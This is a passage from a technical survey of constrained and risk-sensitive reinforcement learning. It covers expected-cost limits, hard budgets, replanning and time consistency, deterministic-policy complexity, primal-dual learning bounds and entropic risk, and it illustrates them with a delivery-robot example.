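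Whatever happened on the first trip, a second shortcut adds 1 to the reward and 1 to the expected cost, because the robot cannot undo a cost it has already incurred. The first shortcut uses 1 of the allowed 1.5, which leaves 0.5. The first trip goes well with probability 0.9, so taking a second shortcut after a good trip would add 0.9 to the overall expected cost. Taking one after an accident adds only 0.1, so only this option fits within the limit. The robot therefore takes a second shortcut only after an accident, and has two accidents with probability 0.01, as often as if it always took both shortcuts. An operator who thinks a second accident is worse than the first could assign it a higher cost, but the state would then have to record the first one.

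### Budgets that hold in every run

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter requirement, that the cost so far must stay within a budget B at every step with probability one. They point out that a car stops when its fuel runs out, even if its expected fuel use is within the limit. If costs are never negative, checking the final total is enough. The intermediate checks matter when a step can restore some of the budget, as refuelling does.

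The planner can handle such a budget by adding the unspent part, b, to the state. Write c(x, a, y) for the cost of taking action a in state x when the next state is y. The highest expected reward from time t onward is then

Vₜ(x, b) = max over a of [ r(x, a) + Σ p(y | x, a) Vₜ₊₁(y, b − c(x, a, y)) ],

where the maximum covers only actions that keep b at zero or above whatever happens next. A state with no such action has value minus infinity, so the planner avoids every path that might lead there. Apart from the larger state, this is the ordinary Bellman recursion.

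With a budget of 10, the delivery robot can have one accident without exceeding the budget. It takes the first shortcut, then takes the second only if the full budget remains. The limit of 1.5 excluded this natural rule.

| Policy after a first shortcut | Mean reward | Mean cost | Probability of one accident | Probability of two accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for the second shortcut | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
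| Second shortcut only after an accident | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Second shortcut only if there was no accident | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0 |

Lowering the limit on the mean does not give the same protection. For any limit d between 0 and 2, taking each shortcut with probability d/2 is optimal, and some runs will have two accidents. McMahan and Zhu show that policies designed for expected-cost limits can exceed a budget by any amount, and that tightening the limit until they stay within the budget can lose any amount of reward.

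Randomization does not help under a hard budget. Every action that a feasible policy takes with positive probability must itself be safe for the budget, so the agent can take the best of them. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) consider infinite runs in which at most M harmful events may occur. They add a countdown from M to the state and prove that, if any policy meets the requirement, some stationary policy on this extended state is optimal.

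However, the extended state can be very large. With costs of 0 and 10 there are few possible totals, but if every step has its own cost, the number of totals can double with each step. McMahan and Zhu show that planning is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. At each step the agent either takes an item, receiving its value as reward and its weight as cost, or leaves it. Finding the best policy is then the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The problem becomes tractable if the costs have few digits, or if they are not too large and the operator tolerates a small overshoot.

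A more fundamental objection is that a hard budget must hold in every possible run, however unlikely. If the detour also had a one-in-a-million chance of an accident, no policy could guarantee a budget of 10, since two accidents would always be possible. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues give a milder example with a budget of 4. Two routes earn 8 at a cost of 5, and a third earns 3 at a cost of 3. A hard budget allows only the third route. Choosing between an expensive route and the cheap one by a fair coin toss would earn 5.5 on average at a mean cost of 4, but half of the runs would be over budget. Jiang and colleagues call the hard budget too conservative here. Their view is reasonable if the cost is money or energy that one run can save for another, but not if 4 is the capacity of a battery.

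### Solving the problem again on the way

Suppose the robot plans a shortcut followed by a coin toss, makes the first delivery, and then solves the constrained problem again. If the limit of 1.5 applies to the costs still to come, the new plan is to take the second shortcut for certain, because its expected cost is 1. A robot that replans this way always takes both shortcuts, so its mean cost is 2, even though each plan met the limit when it was made.

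Counting past costs does not help. An undamaged robot would take the shortcut again, and a damaged one would have no feasible policy because it has already incurred a cost of 10. Even if the damaged robot then takes the detour, the mean cost over all runs is 1.9.

The optimal action at the second delivery therefore depends on where the planning began. Someone who starts there has the whole limit available, while someone who started one delivery earlier has already committed most of it. The information missing from the state is the unused part of the expected cost. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keeps track of it. In state x with an allowance b, the planner chooses an action a and an allowance b_y for each possible next state y such that

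c(x, a) + Σ p(y | x, a) b_y ≤ b.

The robot starts with an allowance of 1.5 and uses 1 on the first shortcut, which leaves 0.5 for the second delivery whether or not it has had an accident. If it solves the problem again with the remaining 0.5, it will toss the coin as planned. The allowance falls by the expected cost of a shortcut when the robot takes it, whereas the unspent budget of the previous subsection falls by the cost that actually occurs, and so only after an accident.

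Replanning can also make the agent worse off in every possible case. Osogami and Morimura (2012), in *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*, describe a traveller from A to C who wants a short mean travel time but limits its entropic risk (θ = 0.1 per minute) to 130 minutes. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and otherwise busy, and the traveller learns which only on reaching one of two intermediate towns, B or B′. Going through B takes 60 minutes in normal traffic and 120 in busy traffic. The best plan is to go to B′ first, then continue through B if traffic is normal and drive directly to C if it is busy. This plan has a mean travel time of 71.2 minutes and an entropic risk of about 128 minutes.

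If the traveller finds busy traffic at B′, the whole trip by the direct road takes 80 minutes with probability 0.8 and 160 minutes with probability 0.2. The entropic risk is now about 144, so the original plan breaks the limit and the traveller has to go through B. A traveller who replans therefore takes the route A–B′–B–C in any traffic, which takes 65 or 125 minutes, and always arrives five minutes later than if they had gone straight to B.

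*When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (Osogami and Morimura, 2015) gives two conditions for the later solution to agree with the earlier one. First, the objective must rank one plan above another today if that plan will be at least as good in every situation that can arise tomorrow and better in some. The mean satisfies this condition. Second, a plan that meets the constraint now must still meet it in every state that the plan can reach. An expected-cost limit generally violates this condition, since an accident raises the expected total from 1.5 to at least 10. A hard budget satisfies it, because the worst possible total can never rise as chance events are settled. The paper also shows that neither condition can be dropped if agreement is to hold for every choice of the other component.

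Their proof that the conditions are sufficient also needs a property that the theorem omits. If the agent replaces the last part of a plan with another continuation that meets the constraint from that point on, the revised plan must also meet the constraint when judged from the start. Otherwise, the agent could not have chosen the revised plan at the start. Hard budgets have this property, but not every constraint does.

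The difference matters for the repair that Osogami and Morimura propose, which is to impose the limit at every state the plan can reach. If the limit of 1.5 applies to the costs still to come, the repair changes nothing for the delivery robot. The coin toss meets the limit at both deliveries. At the second delivery, taking the shortcut for certain also meets it, and the robot will still prefer that when it replans. If the limit applies to the expected total including past costs, the repair works but is severe. The robot can no longer take the first shortcut, because an accident would bring the total to 10 before the second delivery. It takes the detour and then the shortcut, which earns 3. If the limit must also hold after the last trip, the robot can take only detours, and the limit on the mean becomes a hard limit of 1.5 on the total cost of every run.

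*Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) identifies another difficulty with setting limits at every state when the policy must be deterministic. In its example, an agent in state 1 can head left, towards failure, or right, towards state 2, and goes the intended way with probability p. From state 2 it reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise returns to state 1. Each step reduces the reward by one unit, which makes left attractive because it ends the run sooner.

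With p = 0.9, always heading left leads to failure with probability 0.989, whereas heading left once and right on every later visit gives 0.947. Suppose the limit on the failure probability is 0.95. If the current policy is to head right, a single move to the left stays within the limit, so dynamic programming switches the policy to left. Always heading left exceeds the limit, so the algorithm switches back, and it alternates between the two policies forever. Lee and colleagues prevent this with additional, recursively defined constraints.

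### Insisting on a deterministic policy

Operators may have good reasons to avoid randomized policies. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, mentions a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that deterministic policies are more predictable and make it easier to coordinate several agents. But an optimal deterministic policy is much harder to compute. Finding one is NP-hard with a single expected-cost limit, and with two limits, even finding a deterministic policy that meets both is NP-hard.

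The delivery example shows the reason, because after the first shortcut the robot had 0.5 of the limit left and two possible additions, of size 0.1 and 0.9. If the first step could lead to any of 100 states, and the agent chose in each between a safe action and a risky one with its own reward and expected cost, the agent would face a knapsack problem with 100 items. Each item's value and weight would be the risky action's reward and expected cost, multiplied by the probability of reaching that state. A randomized policy can take a fraction of an item, so it can add items in order of value per unit of weight until it reaches the limit, and split the last one. A deterministic policy has to take each item whole or leave it, so the best choice in one state depends on the choices in all the others.

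McMahan's 2024 method reverses the problem by looking for the lowest-cost policy that earns at least a given reward. At each step the agent divides the required reward among the possible next states, and the algorithm rounds these requirements to a manageable set of values. Rounding loses a little reward, but the resulting policy still meets the cost limit and can be made as close to the optimum as desired, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in the inverse of the error. The problem had been known to be NP-hard for nearly 25 years, but no earlier method achieved this for deterministic policies under an expected-cost limit without strong assumptions. McMahan's method handles only one constraint.

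The 2025 method uses the cost allowances described above and can handle several constraints at once, even of different kinds. Dividing an allowance among the next states is a knapsack problem, so the algorithm deals with them one at a time and records how much it has assigned so far. It rounds these amounts up to multiples of a small unit and slightly relaxes the comparison with the allowance, so that it doesn't discard any plan that was feasible before rounding. The errors add up over states and steps. For H steps and S states, McMahan shows that a unit of ε/(1 + (S + 1)H) keeps the policy from exceeding any limit by more than ε. The policy earns at least as much as the best deterministic policy that obeys the limits.

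For a fixed number of limits, and costs that are not too large, the running time is polynomial but can still be very long. With one limit, A actions and step costs that span one unit, the bound is proportional to H⁷S⁶A/ε³. For 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps, this is about 4 × 10²⁴ even at ε = 1, whereas the linear program for randomized policies is routine to solve at that size. The exponents also grow with the number of limits. McMahan shows that some such growth is unavoidable, because if the number of limits increases with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that exceeds none of them by more than ε is NP-hard. The 2025 result therefore settles the theoretical question, but an operator with a large problem will still need heuristics or a randomized policy.

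### Learning with unknown probabilities

If nobody knows the transition probabilities, the agent has to estimate them by acting. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, analyse a primal-dual method, so called because it alternates between the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier λ (the dual variable). The agent learns over many episodes of H steps, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 at each step. An episode proceeds as follows:

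1. The agent estimates the transition probabilities from the frequencies it has observed. It updates the estimates only when the number of visits to some state-action pair at a given step has doubled.
2. It adds a bonus to each reward and subtracts one from each cost. The bonuses shrink as visits accumulate, so actions that the agent has rarely tried look better than they probably are, and it tries them.
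3. It replaces the limit d with a slightly higher limit d′ if small violations are acceptable, and with a slightly lower one if they are not.
4. Starting with λ = 0, it solves an ordinary MDP with the adjusted reward minus λ times the adjusted cost. It then changes λ to λ + η(Ĉ − d′), where Ĉ is the estimated mean cost of the policy it has just found and η is a step size, and keeps λ between 0 and a fixed maximum. It repeats both operations many times.
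5. It follows a mixture of the policies from step 4 for one episode and records the transitions.

The mixture is necessary because the individual policies can alternate between exceeding the limit and staying below it, as in the delivery robot's four-round cycle. Simpler primal-dual methods update the policy and λ once per episode and run the latest policy, so the cost swings occur in operation. The usual guarantees still cover these methods, because the guarantees bound the sum of Cₖ − d over all episodes, where Cₖ is the mean cost of the policy in episode k. In the robot's cycle, three policies exceed the limit by 0.5 and the fourth is 1.5 below it, so the sum is 0. Liu and colleagues also use such a sum to measure violations during learning.

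Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, object that driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the one before. They add up only the excesses over the limit, and in the cycle this sum grows by 1.5 every four rounds, without bound. Which measure is right depends on the purpose of the limit. The cycle does what the operator wanted if the limit is meant to cap the harm from a long series of runs, but if every policy in use has to comply, three quarters of them fail.

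According to *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), learners that solve a linear program in each episode avoid this cancellation, but primal-dual methods scale better to large problems. Müller and colleagues therefore add two terms to the Lagrangian, the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness) and λ²/2, each multiplied by a small number τ. This breaks the tie at the optimal multiplier in favour of one randomized policy, and the updates settle on it instead of circling it.

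For the delivery robot with τ = 0.1, the updates converge to a policy that takes each shortcut with probability 0.79. Its mean cost is 1.59, a little over the limit, because the added terms also shift the solution. With τ = 0.01, the mean cost is 1.51. Müller and colleagues choose τ according to the number of episodes and prove that the average excess per episode tends to zero even without cancellation, the first such result for a primal-dual method. In their simulations, the methods without the added terms did not achieve this.

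### How many episodes learning takes

Suppose first that small violations are acceptable. The aim is a policy whose mean reward is within ε of the optimum and whose mean cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. Liu and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, their method needs about

SAH³ / ε²

episodes to find one with high probability. No method can do better in general even without a cost limit, so at this level of precision the limit adds nothing to the difficulty of learning. If the policy must not exceed the limit at all, the number becomes

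SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²),

where ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit.

A rough calculation explains the additional factor of H²/ζ². To be sure of meeting the limit, the agent must aim below it by a safety margin Δ. This reduces the reward by about λ*Δ, where λ* is the optimal multiplier, which can be as large as H/ζ. To lose no more than ε, the agent must keep Δ below εζ/H, so it must estimate the cost to within εζ/H instead of ε. The number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so this multiplies it by H²/ζ². With 100 states, 5 actions, 50 steps, ε = 1 and ζ = 5, the formulas give about 60 million episodes if small violations are acceptable and 6 billion if they are not, ignoring constants and logarithms.

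Related bounds exist for discounted and long-run average costs. For discounted costs with K limits and small violations allowed, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) obtains K·SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, which is proportional to the number of limits. For long-run averages with no violation allowed, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) obtains SA·h/(ε²ζ²), where h, the sum of two constants of the MDP, replaces the horizon.

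In these results, "no violation" means that the mean cost of the policy the agent returns at the end is within the limit. The policies it uses while learning may exceed the limit, and single runs of the final policy can still exceed it.

Hard budgets are in one respect easier to learn. To distinguish an accident probability of 0.10 from one of 0.11, the agent needs thousands of trials, but if the budget is zero, a single accident proves that an action is unacceptable. Castellano and colleagues show that an agent that can try any action in any state will identify all unsafe state-action pairs after an expected number of trials of at most

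(L + 1) (SA / ρ) ln(SA + 1),

where L is the longest delay before harm can show itself and ρ is a lower bound on the transition probabilities that are not zero. For a positive budget, the same method works on the extended state, which has more states to explore. The bound does not involve ε, because the agent never has to estimate how large a risk is. The difficulty lies in ρ. An accident with a probability of one in a million takes a million trials to discover on average, and without prior knowledge the agent can discover it only by having the accident.

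## Exponential utility

A limit on the mean of C treats a harm of 1,500 in one run out of a thousand the same as a harm of 1.5 in every run. A planner who considers the first worse can minimize the mean of u(C), where the disutility u is an increasing function that gives large totals more than proportional weight. The certainty equivalent of C, u⁻¹(E[u(C)]), is the fixed total with the same disutility as the random one. If u is convex, the certainty equivalent is never below the mean. But most convex functions make planning much harder.

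Howard and Matheson narrowed the choice of utility function in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* by assuming constant risk sensitivity. The reading notes *Paper Note: Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024) state the underlying premise that if every outcome changes by the same amount k, the certainty equivalent also changes by k.

The premise leaves only two kinds of disutility. It implies that someone who judges costs by the shifted function u(z + k) ranks all random costs in the same way as someone who judges them by u(z). In expected-utility theory, two functions give the same ranking only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

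u(z + k) = a(k) u(z) + b(k).

Differentiating with respect to z gives u′(z + k) = a(k) u′(z). A shift by k followed by a shift by m multiplies the slope by a(k) a(m), which must equal a(k + m). The only smooth functions with this property are a(k) = exp(θk). If θ = 0, the slope is constant, u is linear and the certainty equivalent is the mean. Otherwise u is exponential, and the certainty equivalent is the entropic risk

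ρ_θ(C) = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θC)].

A positive θ expresses risk aversion and a negative one a taste for risk. Only positive values matter for safety.

The premise excludes some reasonable attitudes. An operator who can absorb one accident but not two will want the robot to be more careful after the first. Exponential disutility does not make the robot more careful, even though with θ = 0.1 the second accident adds 2.7 times as much disutility as the first. The first accident multiplies the disutility of every possible continuation by the same factor of 2.7, so the ranking of continuations doesn't change.

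### From the mean to the worst case

For small θ, entropic risk is approximately the mean plus a penalty on the variance:

ρ_θ(C) ≈ E[C] + (θ/2) Var(C).

As θ goes to zero, entropic risk approaches the mean total. As θ goes to infinity, it approaches the worst total that can occur. To see why, suppose the worst total is z, with probability p. Then E[exp(θC)] lies between p exp(θz) and exp(θz), so the entropic risk lies between z − ln(1/p)/θ and z. Coraluppi and Marcus (1998), in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove this worst-case limit for finite horizons, including problems where the controller cannot observe the state directly.

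In the two-delivery example, a shortcut costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so its entropic risk is (1/θ) ln(0.9 + 0.1 exp(10θ)).

| θ | Entropic risk of one shortcut | Mean plus θ/2 times the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 5.51 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 9.54 | 23.5 |

The approximation is too low at θ = 0.5 because it leaves out the distribution's skew. At θ = 5 it exceeds 10, the highest cost a single shortcut can have.

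Accidents on the two deliveries are independent, so the entropic risk of two shortcuts is twice that of one. To weigh this risk against reward, suppose that one unit of reward is worth two of cost, and the robot minimizes the entropic risk of C minus twice its reward. A shortcut earns one extra unit of reward, so it is worth taking as long as its entropic risk is below 2. The robot therefore takes both shortcuts when θ is below about 0.15 and neither when θ is higher.

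Entropic risk also ranks the three cases compared earlier, which all have a mean cost of 1. At θ = 0.1, the entropic risk is 1.59 for one planned shortcut, 1.65 for two coin tosses and 1.71 for a single toss. With m = 0.9 + 0.1 exp(10θ), the corresponding means of exp(θC) are m, ((1 + m)/2)² and (1 + m²)/2. Each mean after the first exceeds the previous one by (m − 1)²/4, so the ranking is the same for every positive θ.

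A limit on entropic risk controls single runs far more tightly than a limit on the mean. Applying Markov's inequality to exp(θC) instead of C gives

P(C ≥ z) ≤ exp(−θ(z − ρ_θ(C))).

A limit of 1.5 on the mean allows a harm of 100 to have a probability of 0.015. The same limit on the entropic risk at θ = 0.1 bounds that probability at about 1 in 19,000, and bounds the probability of a harm of 1,500 at about 10⁻⁶⁵.

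### A recursion with products

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The planner can therefore work backward as before, multiplying where the Bellman recursion adds. Let Wₜ(x) be the lowest mean of exp(θ × undiscounted cost from time t onward), starting in state x. After the last step there is nothing left to pay, so W is 1. At every earlier step,

Wₜ(x) = min over a of [ exp(θ c(x, a)) Σ p(y | x, a) Wₜ₊₁(y) ].

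If the cost also depends on the next state y, its exponential moves inside the sum. Writing Vₜ for (1/θ) ln Wₜ turns this into

Vₜ(x) = min over a of [ c(x, a) + (1/θ) ln Σ p(y | x, a) exp(θ Vₜ₊₁(y)) ],

which is the undiscounted Bellman recursion with the entropic risk of the next value in place of its mean.

For the delivery robot with θ = 0.1, the detour earns 1 and contributes a factor of exp(−0.2) = 0.819 at the second delivery. The shortcut earns 2 and contributes exp(−0.4) × 1.172 = 0.786, which is lower, so the robot takes the shortcut. At the first delivery, both factors are multiplied by 0.786, so the robot takes the shortcut again. With θ = 0.5, the factors are 0.368 for the detour and 2.130 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the detour both times.

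The current state and the time are enough because a cost y that the robot has already incurred multiplies every continuation by the same positive number, exp(θy). With other disutilities, y can change which continuation is best. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, treat the general case by adding the cost so far to the state. Their value function for n remaining steps starts from V₀(x, y) = u(y) and satisfies

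Vₙ(x, y) = min over a of Σ p(x′ | x, a) Vₙ₋₁(x′, y + c(x, a)).

For exponential utility, they show by induction that Vₙ(x, y) = exp(θy) hₙ(x), so y drops out of the minimization. Chapman and Smith (2021), in *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model*, reach the same conclusion without extending the state, for models that may have continuous states and actions.

Randomization cannot help either, because the mean of exp(θC) is linear in the probabilities of the agent's next action. The resulting policy is deterministic and time consistent. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that some policy is optimal for every subproblem as well as for the whole. The traveller in Osogami and Morimura's example abandoned a good plan because the example used entropic risk as a limit. A traveller who minimized entropic risk instead would have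 no reason to change plans on the way.

The agent can ignore the past only if it can see the state. Suppose a robot cannot tell whether an accident has damaged it, and damage makes further accidents more likely. To minimize the mean cost, it only needs the probability that it is damaged. This is not enough under exponential utility, because the runs in which it is damaged are also the ones with a high cost so far, which gives more weight to what happens later in those runs. Coraluppi and Marcus describe a remedy in which the agent, when it updates its beliefs, multiplies the weight of each possible state by the exponential of the cost incurred there.

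### Why the exponential is the only choice

The method of Bäuerle and Rieder works for any disutility but needs a larger state. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) ask which criteria a planner can optimize exactly without enlarging the state. They allow a backward recursion that stores the whole probability distribution of the future total for each state and chooses the action whose distribution scores best. A criterion qualifies if this recursion finds an optimal policy in every undiscounted MDP with a finite horizon. They also assume that the criterion is continuous, so that moving a little probability over a short distance changes its value only a little. Under these assumptions, the only criteria that qualify are the mean, the exponential utilities, and any criterion that ranks all distributions in the same way as one of these.

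The proof uses two facts about backward recursion. First, the recursion chooses an action in one state without regard to what might have happened in the others. So if distribution A scores better than B, a 30% chance of A must also score better than a 30% chance of B when the remaining 70% is the same in both cases. By the expected-utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous criterion with this property ranks distributions by the mean of some utility function. Second, the recursion does not use the cost so far, so adding the same constant to A and B must not reverse their order. Only linear and exponential utility functions satisfy this condition. Howard and Matheson assumed essentially the same condition as an attitude to risk, but here it is required for exact planning without an extended state.

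A criterion that can be calculated for a fixed policy cannot always be optimized by choosing the best value in each state. For example, a recursion can compute the variance of C along with its mean, but it cannot find the policy with the lowest variance by choosing the lowest variance in each state. The theorem does not cover quantiles because they are not continuous, but Marthe and colleagues note that quantiles already fail the 30% test. The worst case is not continuous either, since an event with a probability of one in a billion can change it by any amount. However, Coraluppi and Marcus show that it has an exact recursion, which replaces the mean over next states with a maximum.

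### Long-run averages

A system that runs indefinitely has no final total, but its entropic risk per step can approach a limit. For a deterministic stationary policy π, multiply each row of the transition matrix by the exponential of the cost in that state:

Q(x, y) = exp(θ c(x, π(x))) p(y | x, π(x)).

By the multiplicative recursion, the mean of exp(θ × cost of n steps) from state x is the sum of row x in the n-th power of Q. If the process can get from every state to every other and does not move in a fixed cycle, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that these powers grow like λⁿ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of Q. The entropic risk of n steps, divided by n, therefore tends to

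g = (1/θ) ln λ.

Unlike the ordinary average, the entropic average g depends on whether costs come in clusters. Take a system with two states, one costing 0 per step and the other costing 1. If it switches states with probability 0.5 at each step, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the entropic average at θ = 0.5 is 0.56. If it switches with probability 0.1, the ordinary average is still 0.5, but costs come in longer runs and the entropic average rises to 0.83.

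The best policy solves an equation for g and a relative value h(x), which measures how much worse it is to start in x than in a chosen reference state:

exp(θ(g + h(x))) = min over a of [ exp(θ c(x, a)) Σ p(y | x, a) exp(θ h(y)) ].

Howard and Matheson find it by policy iteration, solving this equation for each policy in turn with h set to zero in the reference state.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz warn that the optimal value can depend on the starting state if a policy visits some states only temporarily. Suppose a run starts in a state that costs 1 per step, and at each step it moves with probability 0.1 to a cost-free state, where it stays. The ordinary long-run average is 0. At θ = 0.5, the entropic average is 0.79 from the first state and 0 from the second. The probability of still being in the first state after n steps falls as 0.9ⁿ, but the disutility of having stayed there grows faster,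 as exp(0.5n).

In the 1990s, Steven Marcus and several co-authors extended the theory beyond finite models with a fully visible state. *Risk Sensitive Control of Markov Processes in Countable State Space* (Hernández-Hernández and Marcus, 1996) proves that under suitable conditions the infinite-horizon equation has a bounded solution even with infinitely many states. Coraluppi and Marcus count average cost among the formulations that give stationary optimal policies, whereas discounting generally does not give them. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, results for more general models usually also require θ to be small enough.

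### Choosing θ

The unit of θ is one over the unit of cost. If an operator switches from euros to cents without dividing θ by 100, the robot becomes 100 times as risk-averse. For the same reason, doubling a harm more than doubles its entropic risk. At θ = 0.1, doubling the cost of an accident from 10 to 20 raises the entropic risk of a shortcut from 1.59 to 4.94. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) object to this dependence on scale. They also find θ hard to interpret because it has no clear relation to value at risk or conditional value at risk, and they recommend a measure that optimizes over θ and approximates these quantities.

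To choose θ, one could ask the operator what certain cost is as bad as a 10% chance of a cost of 10. If the answer is 2, θ is about 0.15. But the same θ implies that a 1% chance of a cost of 100 is as bad as a certain cost of 69, although both gambles have a mean cost of 1. An operator who finds this absurd does not have constant risk sensitivity, and no single θ will fit both answers. The exponential is therefore most useful when the possible totals lie within a narrow range. If they range from minor harm to disaster, the disasters can dominate the result even when they are very unlikely.

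### Discounting makes the agent less careful over time

With a discount factor γ, the cost at step t enters the exponent as θγᵗc. An agent that has reached step t therefore acts as if it were starting afresh with a risk aversion of θγᵗ. If W(x; θ) is the lowest mean of exp(θC) from state x, the recursion becomes

W(x; θ) = min over a of [ exp(θ c(x, a)) Σ p(y | x, a) W(y; γθ) ].

The value at one θ depends on the value at a smaller θ, so the best action can change with time even if nothing else changes.

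Suppose the delivery robot works forever with γ = 0.9 per delivery and θ = 0.5, and a unit of reward is still worth two of cost. Its effective risk aversion is 0.157 at the twelfth delivery and 0.141 at the thirteenth. The robot therefore takes the detour twelve times and the shortcut from then on, although the road is as dangerous as before. If it planned again at the thirteenth delivery with θ = 0.5, it would return to the detour. No operator is likely to want this behavior. The designer can avoid it by not discounting, or by applying entropic risk again at each step with the same θ, which is a different criterion.

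Jaquette proved in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) that optimal policies exist under discounted exponential utility but need not be stationary. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through one of Jaquette's examples, in which a gambler with θ = 1 and γ = 0.5 chooses between two gambles every other period. The first pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the second pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. The gambler's best policy is to take the second gamble once and then the first forever.

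In a finite MDP, some optimal policy is stationary from a certain step onward, because the effective risk aversion eventually becomes so small that the agent acts almost as if only the mean mattered. A planner can also stop optimizing once the remaining discounted costs are small. With costs of at most 10 per step and γ = 0.9, a formula given by Coraluppi and Marcus shows that 66 steps of exact planning bring the result within 0.1 of the optimum, whatever fixed policy the agent uses afterward. In *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Sinha and colleagues develop versions of value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming with explicit stopping rules. The resulting policies change over time only in the first N periods, and N grows with the logarithm of the inverse error.

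Policies that change with time are inconvenient for learning, so some researchers look for the best stationary policy instead. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) does this with dynamic programming. According to its related-work section, earlier methods, which mostly searched over smoothly parameterized policies, were not guaranteed to find the best stationary policy. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a more tractable substitute for the criterion, but notes that the two rank stationary policies differently in some MDPs.

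### When the risk is infinite

Without discounting, the effective risk aversion stays constant, but the entropic risk can be infinite even if every run ends. Suppose that a process costs 1 per step and ends with probability 0.1 after each one. The total is n with probability 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, so

E[exp(θC)] = 0.1 exp(θ) / (1 − 0.9 exp(θ)),

provided that 0.9 exp(θ) is below 1. This requires θ < ln(10/9), or about 0.105. The mean cost is 10. The entropic risk is 13.4 at θ = 0.05, 30.3 at θ = 0.1 and 54.6 at θ = 0.105, and just above that it is infinite.

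The first section compared this process with a discounted one. The discounted process has a fixed total, so its entropic risk is 10 for every θ. Su and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue that a risk-averse planner should not model random endings with a discount factor.

Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models*, trace the problem to states that a run visits only finitely often. Such a state contributes a finite amount to an expected sum of costs, equal to its cost times the expected number of visits. But when factors multiply, each further visit can raise the product by a larger factor than it lowers the probability. In their example, a run stays in a state with probability 1/2 and triples its product at each visit, so the mean is the sum of (3/2)ⁿ, which is infinite.

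A risk-averse agent does not have this problem with unbounded gains. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) compares a safe action that earns 6 with a risky one that earns either 2 or an infinite amount, with equal probability. The risky action has an infinite mean, but its entropic value is 2 + ln(2)/θ, so an agent with θ above about 0.17 prefers the safe one. For nonnegative rewards, *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) reports that the optimal value is always finite for a risk-averse planner, but that finiteness requires a further condition for a risk-seeking one.

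An infinite entropic risk can be a useful warning that long runs are too likely for the chosen θ. But if every available policy has infinite risk, the criterion cannot rank them, even if one usually finishes in half the time the others take.

Su and colleagues study undiscounted totals in a finite MDP in which every stationary policy eventually reaches a cost-free end state. They show that if the best achievable entropic risk is finite, some deterministic stationary policy attains it. For a given stationary policy, the risk is finite only if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix Q, restricted to states before the end, is below 1. In the example above, this matrix is the single number 0.9 exp(θ). Earlier work required all rewards to have the same sign, but the result of Su and colleagues also covers mixtures of gains and losses.

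The planner can find the optimal policy by value iteration, starting from zero, or by linear programming. In terms of costs, the linear program is

maximize Σ W(x)

subject to W(x) ≤ exp(θ c(x, a)) Σ p(y | x, a) W(y) for every x and a,

with W fixed at 1 in the end state. If θ is too large, W can grow without limit, and the solver reports this. Policy iteration also works, but it has to start from a policy with finite risk, and Su and colleagues have no practical way to find one.

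Baier and colleagues show that computing the optimal expected product exactly takes polynomial time if every policy is certain to reach an end state and the factors are rational numbers. If some policy might never reach an end state, their algorithm may have to compare huge integers written as products of powers, a task with no known polynomial-time method. Factors such as exp(θc) are usually irrational even if θ and c are rational, which further complicates exact calculation, but rounding avoids this problem in practice.

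### A worst case over models

So far, the case for entropic risk has rested on an attitude to known risks. Another argument starts from doubt about the model. Let P be the probability distribution over runs that the operator's model gives for a policy, and let Q now stand for an alternative distribution. Their relative entropy, KL(Q‖P), is the mean under Q of ln(Q/P). It is zero if the two agree and grows as Q becomes harder to reconcile with P. Entropic risk is then a worst case over models with a penalty for implausibility:

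ρ_θ(C) = max over Q of [ E_Q[C] − (1/θ) KL(Q‖P) ].

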